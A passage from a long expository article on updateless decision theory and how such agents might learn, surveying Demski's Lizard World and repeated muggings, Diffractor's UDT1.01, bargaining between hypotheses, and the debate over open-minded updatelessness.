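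The lizards happen to reward updateful choices, but a broad prior also contains worlds that reward other behaviour, including pointless behaviour. Demski worries that UDT will end up obeying "random imperatives from imaginary Lizards".

### Whether a reasonable prior would be enough

Dai raised the objection about the Bayesian who gives up apples in the hope of a heavenly reward. He asked how Lizard World was any different, and why a reasonable prior wouldn't deal with both by giving such hypotheses little weight. Demski replied that updateful agents can deal with strange hypotheses in ways that don't work for UDT.

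A hypothesis's likelihood function gives the probability of each observation if the hypothesis is true. An updateful agent uses this function to raise or lower the hypothesis's probability as evidence comes in. A prior that favours simple hypotheses can therefore give strange ones a fair amount of weight, provided their likelihoods are sensible. People can also correct an updateful agent by giving it feedback on its estimates of how good outcomes are. A UDT agent can receive the same evidence and feedback, but neither reduces the prior weight of Lizard World.

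That leaves simplicity, and Demski doubts that it helps much. If the lizards reward behaviour in a great many worlds, the hypothesis could be quite short because it needn't describe Earth. If utility has an upper limit, spreading the reward over many worlds leaves less for good behaviour on Earth. But the lizards could avoid this by rewarding only agents that refuse to pay in every other world.

An upper limit on utility helps with the largest rewards. If all utilities lie between 0 and 1, then R can't exceed 1, and a hypothesis with a weight of 0.001 can't overturn a choice that matters by much more than 0.001 on Earth. But few everyday choices matter by as much as a thousandth of the distance between the worst possible outcome and the best.

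Another commenter pointed out that a broad prior would also contain worlds that punish whatever Lizard World rewards, so UDT's behaviour changes only if one kind outweighs the other. Demski accepted that he had overstated the problem, but thought it unlikely that everything would cancel. He settled for the weaker claim that an agent whose broad prior was not designed with this danger in mind will probably meet many situations where other possibilities influence it more than what it knows about its own world.

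The weaker claim is still serious. If Lizard World has a weight of 0.001 under the universal prior and its opposite takes one more bit to describe, the opposite has a weight of 0.0005 and cancels only half the effect. The lizards then need to offer about $9.9 million instead of $4.95 million.

### Simulators who exploit the universal prior

A related argument about the universal prior involves beings who, unlike Demski's lizards, have a motive for what they do. Some short programs generate universes large enough to contain intelligent life. The inhabitants might work out that reasoners elsewhere rely on the universal prior, and might want to influence them. They could simulate one of these reasoners accurately, so that its observations fit their universe as well as the real one. They could then make the simulation diverge from reality at a moment of their choosing. Because their universe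 has a short program, the prior may give the simulation considerable weight.

An updateful reasoner can't use evidence to rule out being in an accurate simulation, since the simulation would produce the same observations as reality. UDT does somewhat better because the agent's policy applies both inside and outside the simulation, and the copies outside usually have far more influence over what the agent cares about. The best policy may then be for the agent to act as if it were outside, even if the prior assigns the simulation a higher probability.

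This defence requires the agent to know what it values. If it has to learn its values by observing people, the simulators can show it something that looks human but has the simulators' aims. A designer might tell the agent to ignore simulations, but would first have to define "simulation" formally, which seems hard. The defence also fails if the simulators offer the agent a large enough reward in their own universe, since they can then influence it in the same way as the lizards.

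One reader of Demski's essay wondered whether an updateless agent with a computable approximation to the universal prior would want to rewrite itself to exclude such hypotheses, and suspected that the answer would depend on the details.

### Hypotheses that care about other worlds

A similar difficulty arises when an agent is unsure what to value. *Geometric UDT* (Demski 2025) develops an example that grew out of an exchange with the commenter cousin_it under Demski's 2024 essay. A superintelligent AI is meant to serve human values, which are equally likely to be about puppies or about rainbows. Within three seconds of starting up, the AI will have seen enough of people to tell which. In rainbow-world, filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 and filling it with puppies is worth nothing. In puppy-world, filling it with puppies is worth 90, because puppies are harder to make, and filling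 it with rainbows is worth nothing.

Under these assumptions UDT learns, because the policy of making whatever humans turn out to value has the highest expected utility, 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95.

The result changes if each hypothesis about human values also assigns value to what happens in the world where the other hypothesis is true. Alex Appel, who posts as Diffractor, noticed this possibility and called such hypotheses "nosy neighbors". Suppose that if people value rainbows, they value them just as much in puppy-world, and if they value puppies, they value them just as much in rainbow-world.

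| Policy | Each hypothesis cares only about its own world | Each hypothesis cares about both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what humans value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what humans don't value | 0 | 95 |

UDT now makes rainbows everywhere. If people in fact love puppies, the AI will soon know it, and will make rainbows anyway.

Demski argues that a utility function can take account of a world that isn't real, because one world can contain facts about what happens in another. Someone in puppy-world might run a detailed simulation of rainbow-world. Even without a simulation, the truths of mathematics include a description of both worlds, or a good approximation to one. People who care about patterns in the Game of Life, a simple mathematical system that generates moving shapes on a grid, even when no computer is running it, already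 have values of this kind. A hypothesis can have the same effect through its account of the facts, for example if Omega creates or destroys puppies based on what it thinks the AI would do in rainbow-world. Lizard World works in this second way, because what happens there depends on what the agent does on Earth.

A designer could give all such hypotheses a probability of zero, but Demski doesn't want to, because human values may really be like this.

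cousin_it objected in the comments that making rainbows everywhere is then the right answer. If people care equally about both worlds, there is no reason to find out which one they are in, and rainbows are cheaper. Demski replied that the even odds describe people's uncertainty about their true values. A policy that ignores those values when they turn out to be about puppies is a catastrophe that the AI could have avoided. In an earlier draft that he left below this reply, however, he seemed to see the force of the objection, and noted that the benefit of matching the AI's values to people's real ones relies on the hypotheses not caring about each other's worlds.

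The disagreement is about whether an agent should choose whatever its prior rates highest. Under the prior, rainbows everywhere is worth 100 and learning is worth 95, so an agent that chooses to learn gives up five points. Demski thinks that people who are unsure of their values should accept this loss, because every version of their values is then at least partly satisfied. Someone who regards the prior as a complete statement of what they want has no reason to accept it.

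### Two conditions for learning

Demski's 2024 essay states two conditions that might separate agents that learn from agents that don't. P₀ is the agent's prior, and P₁, P₂ and so on are the probabilities it would have if it updated on the information it actually receives over time.

- **Learning-UDT:** for every n, there is a time after which all the agent's decisions maximise expected utility according to Pₙ.
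- **Eventual Learning:** at each time t, the agent follows UDT with P_f(t) as its prior, where f(t) increases without limit.

Learning-UDT requires the agent's later decisions to be the best ones by its original prior, P₀, and by every updated version of it (P₁, P₂ and so on). Apart from some early behaviour, the agent still follows UDT with P₀. The condition therefore restricts which priors the agent can have, since the best decisions by P₀ must eventually match the best decisions by the updated priors. Eventual Learning instead changes the decision theory, by letting the prior catch up with the evidence after a delay. According to Demski, an agent that satisfies Eventual Learning and also follows UDT satisfies Learning-UDT.

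The repeated mugging shows how the two conditions differ. Paying every week is best under P₀, but refusing is best under any Pₙ that includes the result of the toss. No decision is best under both, so an agent can't satisfy Learning-UDT here. An agent that satisfies Eventual Learning pays until its prior includes the result, then stops.

With f(t) = t there is no delay, and the agent is updateful. Demski wants a delay, so that an agent facing many muggings with independent coins will learn to pay. Suppose that in week t the agent uses the beliefs it had in week t/2. If Omega tosses a new coin each week, those beliefs include plenty of evidence that Omega keeps its word, but not the latest toss, so the agent pays. If Omega instead asks for payment every week on the basis of the first week's toss, the agent pays once and refuses from the second week onwards. Demski's intuitions favour this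 pattern, but the condition gives no reason to choose t/2 over any other delay.

Demski attributes the main objection to an imaginary critic. An agent whose prior catches up with the evidence is dynamically inconsistent, so it has a reason to rewrite itself before the evidence arrives. The alternative is to give the agent a prior that limits cross-branch entanglements, but the critic says this amounts to advising people to be delusional unless those entanglements are also limited in reality.

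Demski concedes that nothing in reality rules out Lizard World or an endless mugging. He compares the restriction to an assumption learning theorists often make, that the world contains no deadly traps. Nobody believes this assumption, but without it an agent could not rationally experiment, and there would be little to prove about learning. He also suspects that a limited agent might satisfy the restriction automatically, since it can only believe in finitely many specific entanglements at a time. He offers Eventual Learning mainly to show that UDT can easily fail to learn, and doesn't endorse it as a requirement of rationality.

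One commenter thought no general solution was possible, because for any particular fact, an agent either updates on it and loses the strategic benefit of not updating, or refuses to update and stays committed to its original view. Demski agreed about particular facts but thought an agent could still accept some of the offers in a long series. Another commenter proposed dividing the facts by subject, so that the agent keeps its prior about the physical world but learns about logic.

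The essay also questions the critic's assumption that UDT itself is stable. In 2024 Demski knew of no theorem showing that UDT tiles, meaning that a UDT agent would choose successors that reason as it does. He guessed that an agent with a broad prior would rewrite itself out of ignorance. The proof sketch he published with Hsia and Rapoport in 2025 counts against that guess, but only for agents with a coherent prior and logical omniscience. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* claims to weaken these requirements by replacing one exact assumption with an approximate one whose error vanishes on average as the agent learns.

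A complete theorem of this kind would still not show that the agent learns, because an agent that gives Lizard World enough weight to obey the lizards will also want its successors to obey them.

Demski left open whether a rich prior can satisfy Learning-UDT while the agent follows the ordinary UDT procedure. If one can, someone would still have to show that the agent also learns to behave well across a broad class of problems that includes the counterfactual mugging. He credited Diffractor with at least some progress.

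### Limiting the influence of other worlds

In *UDT1.01*, Diffractor (2024) tried to find a version of UDT that a computer could run. The first obstacle is the number of policies. An agent that chooses one of two actions and then receives one of two observations at each of ten steps can face 1,023 different situations. It therefore has 2^1023 policies to compare, and the world may react differently to each. UDT assumes that the agent knows all these reactions from the start. Diffractor complains that theorists put all this information into the prior without explaining where the agent got it.

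No prior could prepare an agent for every possible world of this kind, because for any policy there is a possible world that rewards an agent for following it exactly and punishes the slightest deviation. Diffractor concludes that an agent can learn only if its prior favours a restricted class of worlds, and predicts that any prior with good properties will favour such a class, whether or not its author says so.

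He studies a restriction called local affineness. It requires that changing what the agent does in one situation alters the probability of the next observation in another situation by an amount that doesn't depend on the rest of the policy. In the ten-step example, describing such a world takes about four million numbers, which is large but no longer absurd.

With two actions and two observations, the restriction has a simple form. Let p(s) be the probability that the agent takes the second action in situation s. Then the probability of the second observation at some fixed point is

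c + Σ_s m(s) × p(s),

where c is a constant and m(s) is the influence of situation s on that point. If m(s) is 0.03, switching actions in s raises the probability by three percentage points.

This lets Diffractor measure how far an agent remains bound by its earliest beliefs. The sizes of all the influences on any one point add up to at most 1, since otherwise some policy would push the probability below 0 or above 1. Roughly speaking, the agent's effect on that point outweighs the ordinary consequences of its choice only in situations where the influence is larger than the prior probability of getting there. The prior probabilities of all those situations therefore also add up to at most 1, and their sum is the number of such situations that the agent should expect to enter.

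The bound gives an encouraging result for a modified version of Lizard World. In Demski's original example, the lizards reward only complete agreement with updateful theory, which breaks the restriction because the effect of one refusal depends on all the others. In the modified version, each refusal on Earth adds a fixed amount to the chance of a single $1 billion reward. If Lizard World has a weight of 0.001, the reward is worth $1 million under the prior, while each refusal costs about $4,945. The agent therefore refuses at most 202 times, and after that it pays Omega.

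The bound has two gaps. It uses the agent's own prior probabilities, so on a history that the prior considered very unlikely, the agent may defer to its early beliefs forever. The bound also covers one point at a time. In the repeated mugging, each payment on tails affects a different week on heads, so no single week has much influence on it, yet the agent still pays every week. To rule this out, one would need a stronger condition. Diffractor suggests several, including one that compares influence with probability along a history h:

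(1/n) × Σ_{i≤n} m(h_i) / μ(h_i) → 0 as n grows,

where h_i is the situation after i observations, μ(h_i) is its prior probability and m(h_i) is the size of its influence on an earlier point. If this held for every history and every such point, the share of decisions in which the agent deferred to any finite collection of early selves would shrink to nothing. It is a condition that a good design should meet, and Diffractor doesn't prove that UDT meets it.

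His main result concerns an algorithm, also called UDT1.01, for reacting to information that the agent could not plan for. An agent can decide in advance what to do if the coin lands tails, but to choose that plan it has to calculate how well various policies would do, and it can't have planned for the results of all those calculations. Diffractor therefore thinks that an agent has to "update towards a good way to be updateless". The algorithm uses different beliefs for different effects of an action:

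- For effects on the future, it uses the agent's current beliefs.
- For effects on the past, such as an earlier prediction, it uses the beliefs of the past self who expected the action to matter.
- For effects on other possible worlds, it uses the beliefs of the latest self who didn't yet know which world was real.

Diffractor reports a proof that in any situation the agent could have planned for, whatever it currently does there, using UDT1.01 slightly more often does at least as well as using any other algorithm slightly more often. The result doesn't guarantee that a series of small improvements will reach the best policy overall. In one of his examples, the agent attacks a monster with probability p, and the monster is ready with the same probability. Attacking gains 1 if the monster is unready and 0 if it is ready, and staying away gains 0.5. The expected utility is 0.5 + 0.5p − p²,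 which is highest when p is 1/4. This example satisfies local affineness, but the value of attacking still depends on the agent's whole policy.

Diffractor calls the assumptions behind the proof concerningly strong, and could not simply plug a logical inductor into the algorithm. One assumption is that the agent expects a given action to turn out at least as well if it waits and thinks before choosing it. This fails against a simple opponent that can see a commitment made now but can't predict what the agent will decide later. The sequence was planned to have ten parts, with the algorithm in the eighth, but it lists only five.

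An agent using UDT1.01 would still let Lizard World influence its choices. Its latest self that didn't know which world was real had not yet learned that it was on Earth, and still gave Lizard World its full prior weight.

### Bargaining between hypotheses

Diffractor and Scott Garrabrant both suggested to Demski that an updateless agent could choose its policy as if the hypotheses in its prior were negotiating. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule for dividing the benefits of an agreement, picks the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what each would get without an agreement. A hypothesis with a lot to gain can't simply override the others, because the product is zero if any party gains nothing.

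Demski's 2024 essay illustrates the idea with a mugging that Omega repeats five times, all based on one coin flip. You start with $500, and the heads and tails branches negotiate over how many times to pay. Demski assumes that each branch would have nothing if they failed to agree, so the rule maximises the product of the two branches' final wealth.

| Number of payments | Final wealth on heads | Final wealth on tails | Product |
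|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The best agreement is to pay twice, whereas a UDT agent that values money in proportion to its amount would pay all five times. Bargaining therefore yields the moderate behaviour Demski wanted.

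The calculation does not justify the important assumption. If the branches failed to agree, they would presumably refuse Omega and each keep their $500. Any payment would then leave the tails branch worse off than no agreement, so it would never consent to one. Demski recognises that a mugged branch has nothing to gain, and asks the reader to imagine that the payments are part of a larger bargain.

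An ordinary UDT agent whose utility is the logarithm of its wealth would also pay twice, without any bargaining, because maximising the product of two amounts is the same as maximising the average of their logarithms. If it started with $1,000, it would pay all five times. The number of payments depends on how much the agent can afford and has little to do with whether it has learned anything from the coin.

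*Geometric UDT* replaces this sketch with a definite rule. Divide the prior into hypotheses, and let π₀ be the policy that an updateful agent would follow. The agent then chooses the policy π that maximises

Π_i ( E_i[U | π] − E_i[U | π₀] ),

where Π_i means the product over all the hypotheses, and E_i is the expected utility according to hypothesis i. The agent considers only policies that leave no hypothesis worse off than π₀ does. Demski also describes a version that gives more influence to more probable hypotheses.

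In the example of puppies and rainbows, the updateful policy makes whatever people value. When each hypothesis assigns value to what happens in both worlds, this policy gives the puppy hypothesis 90 and the rainbow hypothesis 100. Making rainbows everywhere would give the puppy hypothesis nothing, so the rule excludes that policy. No other policy gives one hypothesis more without giving the other less, so the agent can do no better than to learn what people value and act on it.

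A policy chosen this way is still optimal under some prior, though not the one the agent started with. Demski calls the original prior "honest" and the one that results from the bargaining "fair". The rule thus offers a way to choose UDT's prior that doesn't depend on accuracy. However, it takes the honest prior as given, so it doesn't explain where that prior comes from.

Lizard World is still a problem under the new rule. Demski had hoped that a fair prior would concede little to hypotheses that require so much of other worlds. The rule does protect the agent from lizards who reward pointless behaviour, because an updateful agent wouldn't obey them and obeying would make the Earth hypothesis worse off. But the lizards in the original example reward updateful behaviour, which π₀ already provides. Paying Omega would make the Lizard World hypothesis worse off, so it can veto the payment however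 small its prior weight.

How the agent divides its prior into hypotheses matters as much as the rule, because the division determines which facts the agent is updateless about. If "the coin lands heads" and "the coin lands tails" are separate hypotheses, paying loses money under the tails hypothesis, and the agent refuses. If they belong to a single hypothesis on which Omega tosses a fair coin, paying gains $4,950 on average under that hypothesis, and the agent pays. Demski gives no method for dividing the prior.

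A broad prior also brings back the original difficulty. Suppose two hypotheses about values are exact opposites, so whatever is good under one is equally bad under the other. Neither can gain without the other losing, so both gain nothing from any permitted policy and the product is always zero. The agent then has no reason to prefer an agreement that would benefit all the other hypotheses. Demski acknowledges that one such pair spoils the rule, and thinks hypotheses with opposites will be common in systems built by machine learning. He suggests seeking agreement only among a "winning coalition" of hypotheses that is very likely to include human values, but the designer would then have to decide which hypotheses the agent may ignore.

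## Revising the prior by reflection, 2023 to 2026

Bargaining changes the weights on hypotheses that the agent already has. An agent smaller than its world will also encounter possibilities that its prior never included. In July 2023, Macé, Clifton and Kollin asked in *Open-minded updatelessness* what an updateless agent should do when it becomes aware of such a possibility.

They distinguish uncertainty from unawareness. A board game player who is unaware of a rule hasn't assigned it any probability, even a low one, because they have never thought of it. If the player discovers the rule halfway through a game, conditionalization can't describe the change in their beliefs, since it only shifts probability among possibilities they had already considered.

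A closed-minded agent, in Macé and colleagues' terms, ignores the discovery and carries on with its plan. This keeps it dynamically consistent, but the plan may have been poor. If the new rule forbids the next planned move, the plan gives no guidance. An open-minded agent asks what prior it should have started with if it had known of every possibility it knows of now. It then follows the policy that looks best by that prior, among those consistent with what it has already done. Ordinary evidence still doesn't change the weights in the prior.

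### A game of Chicken

Macé and colleagues illustrate the idea with Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each can either swerve or dare the other by driving straight on. Alice's opponent moves first but can predict her policy perfectly. A normal opponent swerves if Alice would answer a dare with a dare, and otherwise dares. A crazy opponent dares whatever Alice's policy is. Alice's payoffs depend on how she would respond to a dare:

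| Opponent | Alice would dare | Alice would swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 (the opponent swerves) | −1 (the opponent dares) |
| Crazy | −10 (they crash) | −1 (the opponent dares) |

If Alice gives the crazy type a prior probability c, a policy of daring is worth −10c and a policy of swerving is worth −1. She should swerve if c is above 1/10.

Suppose Alice has never thought of crazy opponents. She plans to dare and expects her opponent to swerve. The opponent dares, and it then occurs to her that some drivers might always dare. A closed-minded Alice dares anyway, while an open-minded Alice first works out what c should have been. If she divides probability equally among the types she can think of, c is 1/2, daring is worth −5, and she swerves. If she instead considers how evolution shapes the reasoning of possible opponents, she might settle on 1/20 and dare. An updateful Alice would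 swerve whatever c was, because once the opponent has dared, her payoff is −1 for swerving and −10 for daring.

Alice's open-mindedness lowers her payoff against a normal opponent. He can foresee that a dare will make her think of the crazy type and swerve, so he dares, and she gets −1 where a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues call such an agent exploitable. They also define an agent that revises its policy only when nobody could exploit the revision. In this game that agent always dares, which has an expected payoff of −5 under the prior with even odds. No policy here both avoids exploitation and does best by the revised prior, and Macé and colleagues prefer the latter. They argue that Alice would have chosen to swerve had she known of both types from the start, so she has lost nothing by her own revised standard.

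One commenter thought that Alice could avoid the problem by building some caution into her original probabilities. One of the theory's defenders agreed that she should reserve some probability for the hypothesis that everything she has thought of is wrong. This might stop her from committing rashly. But once she thought of a specific alternative, she would still need a way to decide how to divide the reserved probability.

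### Principles for setting a prior

The definition of an open-minded agent depends on the prior that it "should have" had. Macé and colleagues treat the theory that supplies this prior as an input to their own. They discuss one popular rule, reverse Bayesianism, which says that when an agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it should keep the ratio P(A)/P(B) the same for any incompatible possibilities A and B it already knew of. The rule doesn't say how much probability the new possibility should get. Some philosophers also reject it as a general norm, because a new possibility can affect how likely the old ones are relative to each other. For example, a detective who thinks two suspects are equally likely to be guilty may suspect one more after realising that someone could have forged an alibi.

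They say a complete solution would be a procedure that gives a prior for any set of possibilities, for example by weighting them equally or by giving more weight to simpler or more natural hypotheses. They also want the agent to be able to change its prior when it discovers a better principle for setting priors, especially priors over mathematics, but they leave this as an extension and aren't sure such principles exist. One of the three later described the original idea as covering both kinds of revision, and said the second would allow an "objective" prior if there turned out to be one.

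Daniel Kokotajlo, who introduced commitment races, doubted that open-minded updatelessness could deal with mathematics. An open-minded agent reconstructs a prior by setting aside its observations, but it keeps what it has worked out by reasoning. Suppose it thinks of a mathematical statement and proves it at the same moment. To stay updateless, it has to use the probability it would have given the statement had it thought of it earlier, and nobody knows how to assign that probability. One reply, which is correct, was that every decision theory with a logical prior has this difficulty. Open-minded updatelessness therefore needs the kind of prior that the work of 2012 to 2018 failed to supply.

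### Trusting one's own prior

A subjectivist would deny that the agent should have had any prior other than the one it did have. In Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, an imagined critic supports this position with an argument from the philosopher Ben Levinstein. If an agent rates possible sets of beliefs by how well it expects each to guide its later decisions, it will tend to rate its own highest, so it has no reason to want others.

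Demski answers that this holds only for beliefs the agent can write out in full. Alice may think that Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers because he has seen more of the evidence, without knowing what he believes. If she trusts him completely, her probabilities satisfy

P_A(X | P_B(X) = y) = y,

so on learning that Bob gives X a probability of 80%, she gives it 80% too. She can trust her own later self in the same way.

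The critic replies that this formula makes a change of prior unnecessary, since Alice can treat Bob's beliefs as one more observation and plan for it. Demski objects that Alice may be too small to make such a plan. She would have to represent everything her later self might believe, and her later self may be as large as she is or larger. If it assigns one of ten levels of confidence to each of only 1,000 statements, it can have 10^1000 different sets of beliefs. Adopting the new beliefs when they arrive may be far easier than planning a response to each possible set.

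Demski supposes that designers know exactly what humans value and how to build a working UDT agent, and only need to choose its prior. He sets computing power aside because the critic could otherwise treat UDT as an ideal that limited agents approximate. The critic advises against a broad prior such as Solomonoff's, which would lead the agent to sacrifice human interests for the sake of worlds that humans don't believe in. Building too much knowledge into the prior would also be a mistake, since the agent would turn down trades that humans would endorse. The critic recommends the human prior, but nobody knows exactly what that is.

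Suppose the designers have narrowed their own prior down to two candidates, P₁ and P₂. They can't tell which is theirs, though a superintelligent AI could. By the standards of P₁, an AI that followed UDT with even odds on the two candidates would cause a catastrophe. The critic concedes that the AI should update on which candidate is correct. Demski then points out that people, like the AI, don't know exactly what their own prior is, so they have the same reason to revise it as they learn.

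cousin_it didn't see why this needed a new theory. In his example, one of two envelopes contains $100 and opening the other costs $10,000. Finding out which is which takes a long computation. A UDT agent with time to do the computation will do it and open the right envelope. Without time, it will leave both alone, because opening one at random loses $4,950 on average. Demski's answer was the nosy hypothesis that later became the example of puppies and rainbows. One such hypothesis would say that the left envelope contains $100 even in the world where the right one does. He admitted that this may be nonsense, but said that a broad prior will contain a good deal of nonsense, and that it is hard to remove without learning.

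The exchange supports Demski only if an AI holding one candidate prior would care what happens in worlds where another is correct. Otherwise, an AI using ordinary UDT can plan to find out which prior is correct and act on the answer. When the condition holds, the bargaining rule in *Geometric UDT* gives each candidate at least as much as an updateful AI would have. Demski presents the rule as an explicit model of some of Macé and colleagues' ideas, and believes it applies to uncertainty about the correct prior as well as to uncertainty about values.

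### A standard for priors

Demski describes people in this position as uncertain about which beliefs they endorse, correcting his earlier description of them as uncertain about their own beliefs. For example, someone might discover that evolution had left them with some strong expectation and decide that it was a bad basis for choosing policies. Demski compares his position to Yudkowsky's account of morality, in which right and wrong depend on human values but people can still be mistaken about them.

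Similarly, he would call a coin toss fair if he could naturally see it as part of a sequence in which about half the tosses land heads, with no other pattern that his limited intelligence could exploit. This explains how a prior can properly give tails a probability of one half when the coin was always going to land tails. But the explanation depends on which sequence he chooses. Demski's 2017 method of averaging over many problems needed the same choice, and he had no general way to make it.

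Wei Dai also declined to say that priors are purely subjective. In 2009 he had leaned towards treating the weights on worlds as values. In his comments on Demski's essay, he said that philosophers still have to work out what priors are and, if they are not entirely subjective, what they should contain. He thought the problems were real but had more to do with philosophy than with learning. Demski agreed that philosophy and learning were very close here. If philosophers could settle the right prior, a designer could give it to a UDT agent and leave the theory unchanged, but if the agent itself has to find out which prior it endorses, the theory needs a rule for changing priors.

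Demski's short entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, last edited in May 2026, defines the approach as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence. The definition covers both Macé and colleagues' theory and Demski's own, but it doesn't specify which changes an agent should allow.

### What a revision costs

Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on updateless reasoning about mathematics, doubts that any general rule could specify which information an agent should use. Suppose an agent might one day face a counterfactual mugging based on the trillionth digit of pi. If it learns the digit and lets this affect its choice, it can no longer cooperate with the version of itself for which the digit has the other parity. If it doesn't learn the digit, it may lack a fact that would have helped it elsewhere. Soto argues that every piece of information involves the same tradeoff.

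An agent cannot avoid the choice by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use. If that decision depends on what the facts are, the agent is already updating on them. Otherwise, it is being updateless about the facts it leaves out.

Yudkowsky disputed that an updateless agent has any reason to fear information. He held that learning is just responding to news as one's past self would have wanted, and that an agent that does this never needs to remain ignorant. This removes the danger in learning a fact, but the past self's wishes depend on its prior. An agent that fixed its prior after three seconds' thought will use all its later knowledge to carry out wishes based on that prior. Soto worries mainly about such agents.

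He made the same objection to Demski's proposal that an agent should update on which beliefs it endorses. Those beliefs are also part of reality, so another agent could punish the agent for updating on them. Before the agent knows what world it is in, it can't tell safe updates from unsafe ones. Demski was willing to assume, when proving theorems, that nobody would punish this update, provided the theory also behaved fairly sanely if someone did.

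Demski answered that an agent can still accept some of the offers in a long series. In the weekly mugging on a single toss, an agent that pays for ten weeks and then stops has an expected gain of $49,500 under its prior, ignoring discounting. Stopping limits its loss to $1,000 if the coin landed tails, but gives up $4,950 of expected gain in each later week. Soto replied that the choice is just as sharp for each single offer, and Demski thought the two views compatible.

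They still disagreed about what kind of research could help. Soto thought that no procedure would do well in every environment, so researchers should study the priors humans actually have and the environment humans live in. Researchers might then learn to recognise the kinds of information that usually cause trouble. Demski preferred to prove results under simplifying assumptions and then make the assumptions more realistic, since the essential picture often survives. For example, most predictions of Newton's theory of gravity also follow from general relativity.

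Soto's model of a reasonable compromise resembles Demski's policy selection. In it, a small agent with little computing time recommends policies to a big agent. Both agents learn, but the small one learns much more slowly. If the small agent favours paying Omega, the big agent will pay for a long time, though the small agent may eventually change its mind. Soto thinks any problem this doesn't solve is unsolvable in principle. The framework he and Demski built with logical inductors still left what to update on as a free parameter.

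A defender of open-minded updatelessness offered a partial answer to Soto. If an agent knows a specific reason why further revision would hurt it, such as another agent that punishes revision, and gives that reason enough weight, the theory can recommend that the agent stop revising. If it knows of no such reason, it would be arbitrary to expect revision to do more harm than good. This answer justifies revising when there is no particular threat, but the agent still gives up whatever it would have gained by keeping its earlier prior.

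### Mistakes that last

Cole Wyeth's *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025) is more critical of early priors. Wyeth accepts the usual arguments that a rational agent's beliefs should be consistent. But consistent beliefs can still be false, and he regards a prior that captures nothing about reality as a mistake. He expects updating to bring reasonable priors into agreement in practice, which limits the harm, but an updateless agent doesn't benefit from this.

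Wyeth asks how far back an updateless agent should go for the beliefs that govern it. He talked to updateless decision theorists for a week and found no agreed answer. On the strongest view, the agent should keep every commitment it would have made before it existed, since other agents may have studied its code when deciding whether to create it. It would have to base those commitments on pure reason alone. Wyeth doubts that any prior would be safe to use this way unless it already contained nearly perfect knowledge of our universe.

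Someone might reply that such an agent does well on average across every mathematically possible universe, but Wyeth sees no direct reason to think those universes are real. Even if they are, he expects agents that care about all of them to lose out, within our universe, to agents that care only about ours.

A more moderate version would use the beliefs the agent had shortly after its creation, once it knew some basic facts. Wyeth argues that the agent couldn't simply make all its commitments then, because no agent can think through every possible commitment at once. It has to work out later what it would have wanted to commit to, so updatelessness already assumes that the agent has limited computing power. Wyeth objects most strongly to the natural next step, which is to use the earlier self's mathematical beliefs as well. He writes that he "just would not build a robot that way," since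 it might follow a stupid strategy forever because it once made a mistake in mathematics.

Wyeth allows that UDT might contain its own solution, a prior that makes nearly all commitments look bad until the agent is smart. He would be fascinated to see such a prior but doesn't construct one. Under it, the plan "pay Omega once you understand a great deal about Omega" would have to look better than the plan "pay anyone who tells you this story". The agent would therefore have to believe from the outset that it is a poor judge of who is predicting it while it is ignorant. It wouldn't need to know the facts about Omega, but it would need sensible beliefs about its own reasoning before it had done much reasoning.

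His alternative begins with evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by the outcomes the agent would expect if it learned that it had taken that action. The agent uses everything it currently knows to choose a policy for the future, and modifies itself to follow that policy. LessWrong users call the result "Son of EDT". It should do well on problems like Newcomb's if the agent anticipated them before modifying itself. It would have no reason to pay Omega over a coin flip whose result the agent already knew when it modified itself.

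An agent that could modify itself freely might do so as soon as it was created, when it knew almost nothing, and would then have many of UDT's problems. Wyeth hopes that mathematics would cause less trouble, because the agent might need to do a great deal of it before concluding that it should modify itself, and could use the results when it did. He also thinks it is obviously unsafe to give a newly created agent the means to modify itself, and doesn't consider this a fault in its decision theory.

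Soto largely shares Wyeth's outlook, but notes that choosing a successor in this way amounts to committing to a policy for the whole future. If an agent chooses by maximising expected value, the only successor that never wants a further change is one that keeps the agent's current beliefs as its prior forever. Son of EDT therefore takes its prior from a later time but still has to treat it as final. Wyeth concedes that the scheme is "ramshackle" and that the agent might go through a series of increasingly obscure modifications. He thinks there may be no unified theory of rationality to replace it.

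### Learning only about logic

The researcher Vanessa Kosoy agrees with Soto that an agent can't both learn and remain perfectly updateless. In a comment on Demski's essay, she proposed that an agent should keep its prior about physics but learn about logic and act on what it learns. Since a coin is physical, such an agent would presumably pay in a counterfactual mugging even after seeing tails. If the mugging used a digit of pi instead, the agent would presumably stop paying once it had learned to predict the digit. This proposal fits the common intuition that the two cases differ, and it avoids Wyeth's strongest objection, because an early mistake in mathematics wouldn't bind the agent forever.

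Kosoy says that the no-regret criterion of Formal Computational Realism formalizes this idea. In learning theory, an agent's regret is the difference between what it earned and what the best policy in some class would have earned. An agent has no regret if its average regret per decision shrinks towards zero, so it can meet this standard despite poor beliefs at the start. Kosoy believes that her criterion implies something like Demski's Eventual Learning, but describes a formal proof as future work. Demski's condition also makes an agent stop paying for an old coin toss. An agent that never updated about physics would keep paying, so any such implication would seem to require a version of the condition limited to logic.

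Formal Computational Realism appears to be a later name for infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory of naturalized induction that Kosoy developed with Alex Appel. Naturalized induction is learning by a reasoner that is part of the world it studies. Kosoy discussed the theory in a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. Wyeth says he departs from the theory, as he understands it, by treating mathematical universes merely as something agents reason about in order to succeed in the real one.

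One difficulty with the proposal is that the 2012 argument about an AI writing its successor applies to an agent that learns about logic. Before it calculates the digit, such an agent would still prefer a successor that pays. Observations and calculations also aren't always easy to separate. Someone who reads a digit of pi from a calculator's screen makes a physical observation and learns a mathematical fact at once. Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the commitment-races post, raised this doubt about open-minded updatelessness, and it applies at least as strongly to a theory that treats the two kinds of fact differently. Lizard World also remains a problem if the agent's prior treats it as a physical possibility.

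### Whether an agent would keep its own design

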